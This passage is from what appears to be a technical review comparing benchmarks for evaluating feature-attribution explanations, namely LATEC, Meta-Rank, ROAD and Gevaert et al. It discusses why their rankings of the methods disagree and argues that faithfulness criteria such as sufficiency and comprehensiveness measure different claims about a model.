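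The supplement to *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* also objects that ROAD contradicts the facts, because with integrated gradients, gradient times input and DeepLIFT, accuracy fell faster when the least relevant pixels were removed first than when the most relevant ones were. This is a contradiction only if the maps are known to be right. All three methods produce signed scores, and as in ROAR, the pixels with the most negative scores may lie on the object, so ROAD's result may reflect a real property of the signed ranking.

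### Do rankings carry over to other models and datasets?

Klein and colleagues conclude from LATEC that rankings typically generalize well across datasets and networks, with Grad-CAM, its relatives and LRP as the main exceptions between networks. Meta-Rank concludes the opposite. The two benchmarks differ in three ways that could explain the disagreement.

Only six methods appear in both studies: the vanilla gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, DeepLIFT and LRP. LATEC also includes Expected Gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP, which usually rank near the top, and Kernel SHAP and LIME, which usually rank near the bottom. Methods at the extremes keep the correlation between rankings high even if all the methods between them change order.

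Meta-Rank and LATEC also use different metrics. Meta-Rank ranks attribution methods by one kind of removal test, while LATEC averages 11 faithfulness metrics before comparing datasets or networks.

Averaging by itself makes rankings look more stable. If any two single rankings have a correlation r, two averages of n such rankings have a correlation of approximately

$$r_n=\frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

If every pair of single rankings has a correlation of r = 0.3, two averages of n = 11 rankings each have a correlation of 0.83. Meta-Rank could therefore report that single rankings are weakly related while LATEC reports that averages are strongly related, and both would be right about the same data.

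However, LATEC's averages are less stable than its conclusion suggests. The appendix gives the mean faithfulness rank of each method on each dataset, rounded to whole numbers, so anyone can apply Meta-Rank's measure to them. For the 17 methods on images, the Spearman correlations are roughly:

| Datasets compared | Correlation of LATEC's mean ranks |
|---|---|
| ImageNet and aerial scenes | 0.64 |
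| Aerial scenes and retina scans | 0.60 |
| ImageNet and retina scans | 0.46 |

None of them would count as strong in Meta-Rank. The vanilla gradient has a mean rank of 8 on ImageNet and 12 on retina scans, and guided backpropagation has mean ranks of 7 and 11. Klein and colleagues call such differences minor because they judge them by the change in mean rank, and most of the standard errors are between 1 and 2 places. But most of the means lie between 6 and 13, so a small change can move a method past several others.

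Comparing networks gives a similar result. For the 14 methods that LATEC ran on two convolutional networks and a transformer, the convolutional and transformer rankings have a correlation of 0.72. The correlation is 0.60 for the six methods shared with Meta-Rank. Without the four methods at the extremes (Expected Gradients, DeepLIFT SHAP, Kernel SHAP and LIME), the correlation for the rest of the 14 is only 0.26. Removing the extremes always lowers a correlation, but Meta-Rank includes none of these four, so the 0.26 is closer to the comparison Meta-Rank made. Grad-CAM ranks 3rd of 14 on the convolutional networks and in the middle of the 17 methods on the transformer.

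The data from LATEC and Meta-Rank agree more than their conclusions do. In LATEC, a few results hold across networks and datasets, especially the high ranks of Expected Gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP on images, but the order of the middle-ranked methods depends on the network and the dataset. For the six methods that LATEC and Meta-Rank share, the two rankings have a correlation of 0.77, though with only six methods this could be due to chance. Both rank gradient times input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT above the vanilla gradient and LRP, and most of the difference between the rankings comes from guided backpropagation.

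Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, had reached a conclusion closer to Meta-Rank's. They tested 14 methods on eight datasets, from MNIST to ImageNet, using 256 correctly classified images from each. Results on one dataset didn't necessarily hold on another. DeepLIFT SHAP, which ranked first on images in LATEC, didn't always beat plain DeepLIFT, which takes less computation. They recommend running a small benchmark on one's own model and data before using a computationally intensive method.

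Before ranking the methods, their procedure tests whether each one does significantly better than a map of random numbers. LATEC and Meta-Rank both lack this step. Without it, a method can rank 5th of 17 and still be no better than chance, as several popular methods were in ROAR.

### Whether the metrics measure the same thing

Averaging makes sense if the metrics are imperfect measurements of one quantity. Psychologists check this for questionnaires by testing whether questions meant to measure the same trait get similar answers. Tomsett and colleagues applied such reliability tests to attribution metrics in 2020. According to Gevaert and colleagues' summary of the results, the metrics didn't appear to measure the same property, and the scores depended heavily on details such as whether the test replaced pixels with zeros or noise, and whether it removed the most or the least important pixels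 first.

Gevaert and colleagues repeated the analysis with more metrics and methods and came to the same conclusion. Part of the reason is that metrics evaluate different parts of a map, and a method can find the top pixels correctly but give inaccurate scores to the rest. Their deletion test removes at most 15% of the pixels, so it checks only the highest scores. Removing the least relevant pixels first checks the lowest scores. Sensitivity-n checks the whole map by removing random sets of n pixels and computing the correlation between the fall in the output and the sum of the removed pixels' scores.

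Another problem with Sensitivity-n is that it usually draws only 100 random sets of pixels, which is very few for an image with tens of thousands of pixels. An image has far fewer superpixels, so Gevaert and colleagues remove random groups of those instead and report that this gives a clearer signal on large images. Some of the disagreement between metrics is therefore noise that a better procedure can reduce.

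Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that much of the disagreement would remain even without noise. In their view, "faithful" means that an explanation makes an accurate claim about the model, but a map or a list of important features doesn't fix what the claim is. They rewrite eight criteria in a common form with three parts:

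- the altered inputs with which the criterion compares the original
- the change in the output that counts in the explanation's favour
- the way the criterion combines the comparisons into one number

They also prove that some criteria rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of these are comprehensiveness, the fall in the output when the selected features are removed, and sufficiency, the fall when only the selected features are kept. (This is not LATEC's metric of the same name.) A small model shows how they can conflict:

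$$f(a,b,c)=\max(a,b)+0.5\,c .$$

If all three inputs are 1, the output is 1.5. Keeping only a gives an output of 1.0 and keeping only c gives 0.5, so a ranks higher on sufficiency. Removing a changes nothing, because b takes its place, while removing c lowers the output by 0.5, so c ranks higher on comprehensiveness. Both rankings are correct, since a alone produces most of the output and no other feature can replace c.

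Insertion tests, like sufficiency, measure whether the features a method ranks highest are enough to produce the model's prediction, while deletion tests, like comprehensiveness, measure how much the prediction changes when those features are removed. These are different claims about the model, so the average of a method's two ranks doesn't measure either one, and adding more metrics doesn't help.

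Shanklin and colleagues would instead choose the criterion according to the purpose of the explanation. Their example is a procedure by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo for telling people why they were refused credit, as United States law requires. The procedure names the factors with the largest Shapley values relative to an approved applicant. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value splits the 4 points into 2 and 2, so a notice with two reasons names the late payments and the inquiries. But correcting either omitted factor would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either named one. The notice therefore names the wrong factors for someone looking for an error in their credit record, although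 its Shapley values are exact.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the criteria measure different quantities, and aren't just imperfect measurements of one, because their common form reproduces each criterion exactly. This is weak evidence, since any formula that the form can express would pass this test, including a bad approximation of another formula. Better support is that a map can be interpreted as several different claims. This explains why deletion and insertion disagree, but not every conflict in LATEC. Pixel flipping and deletion both check whether removing the top pixels lowers the output, so if integrated gradients ranks 10th on one and 1st on the other, the likelier cause is a difference in settings.
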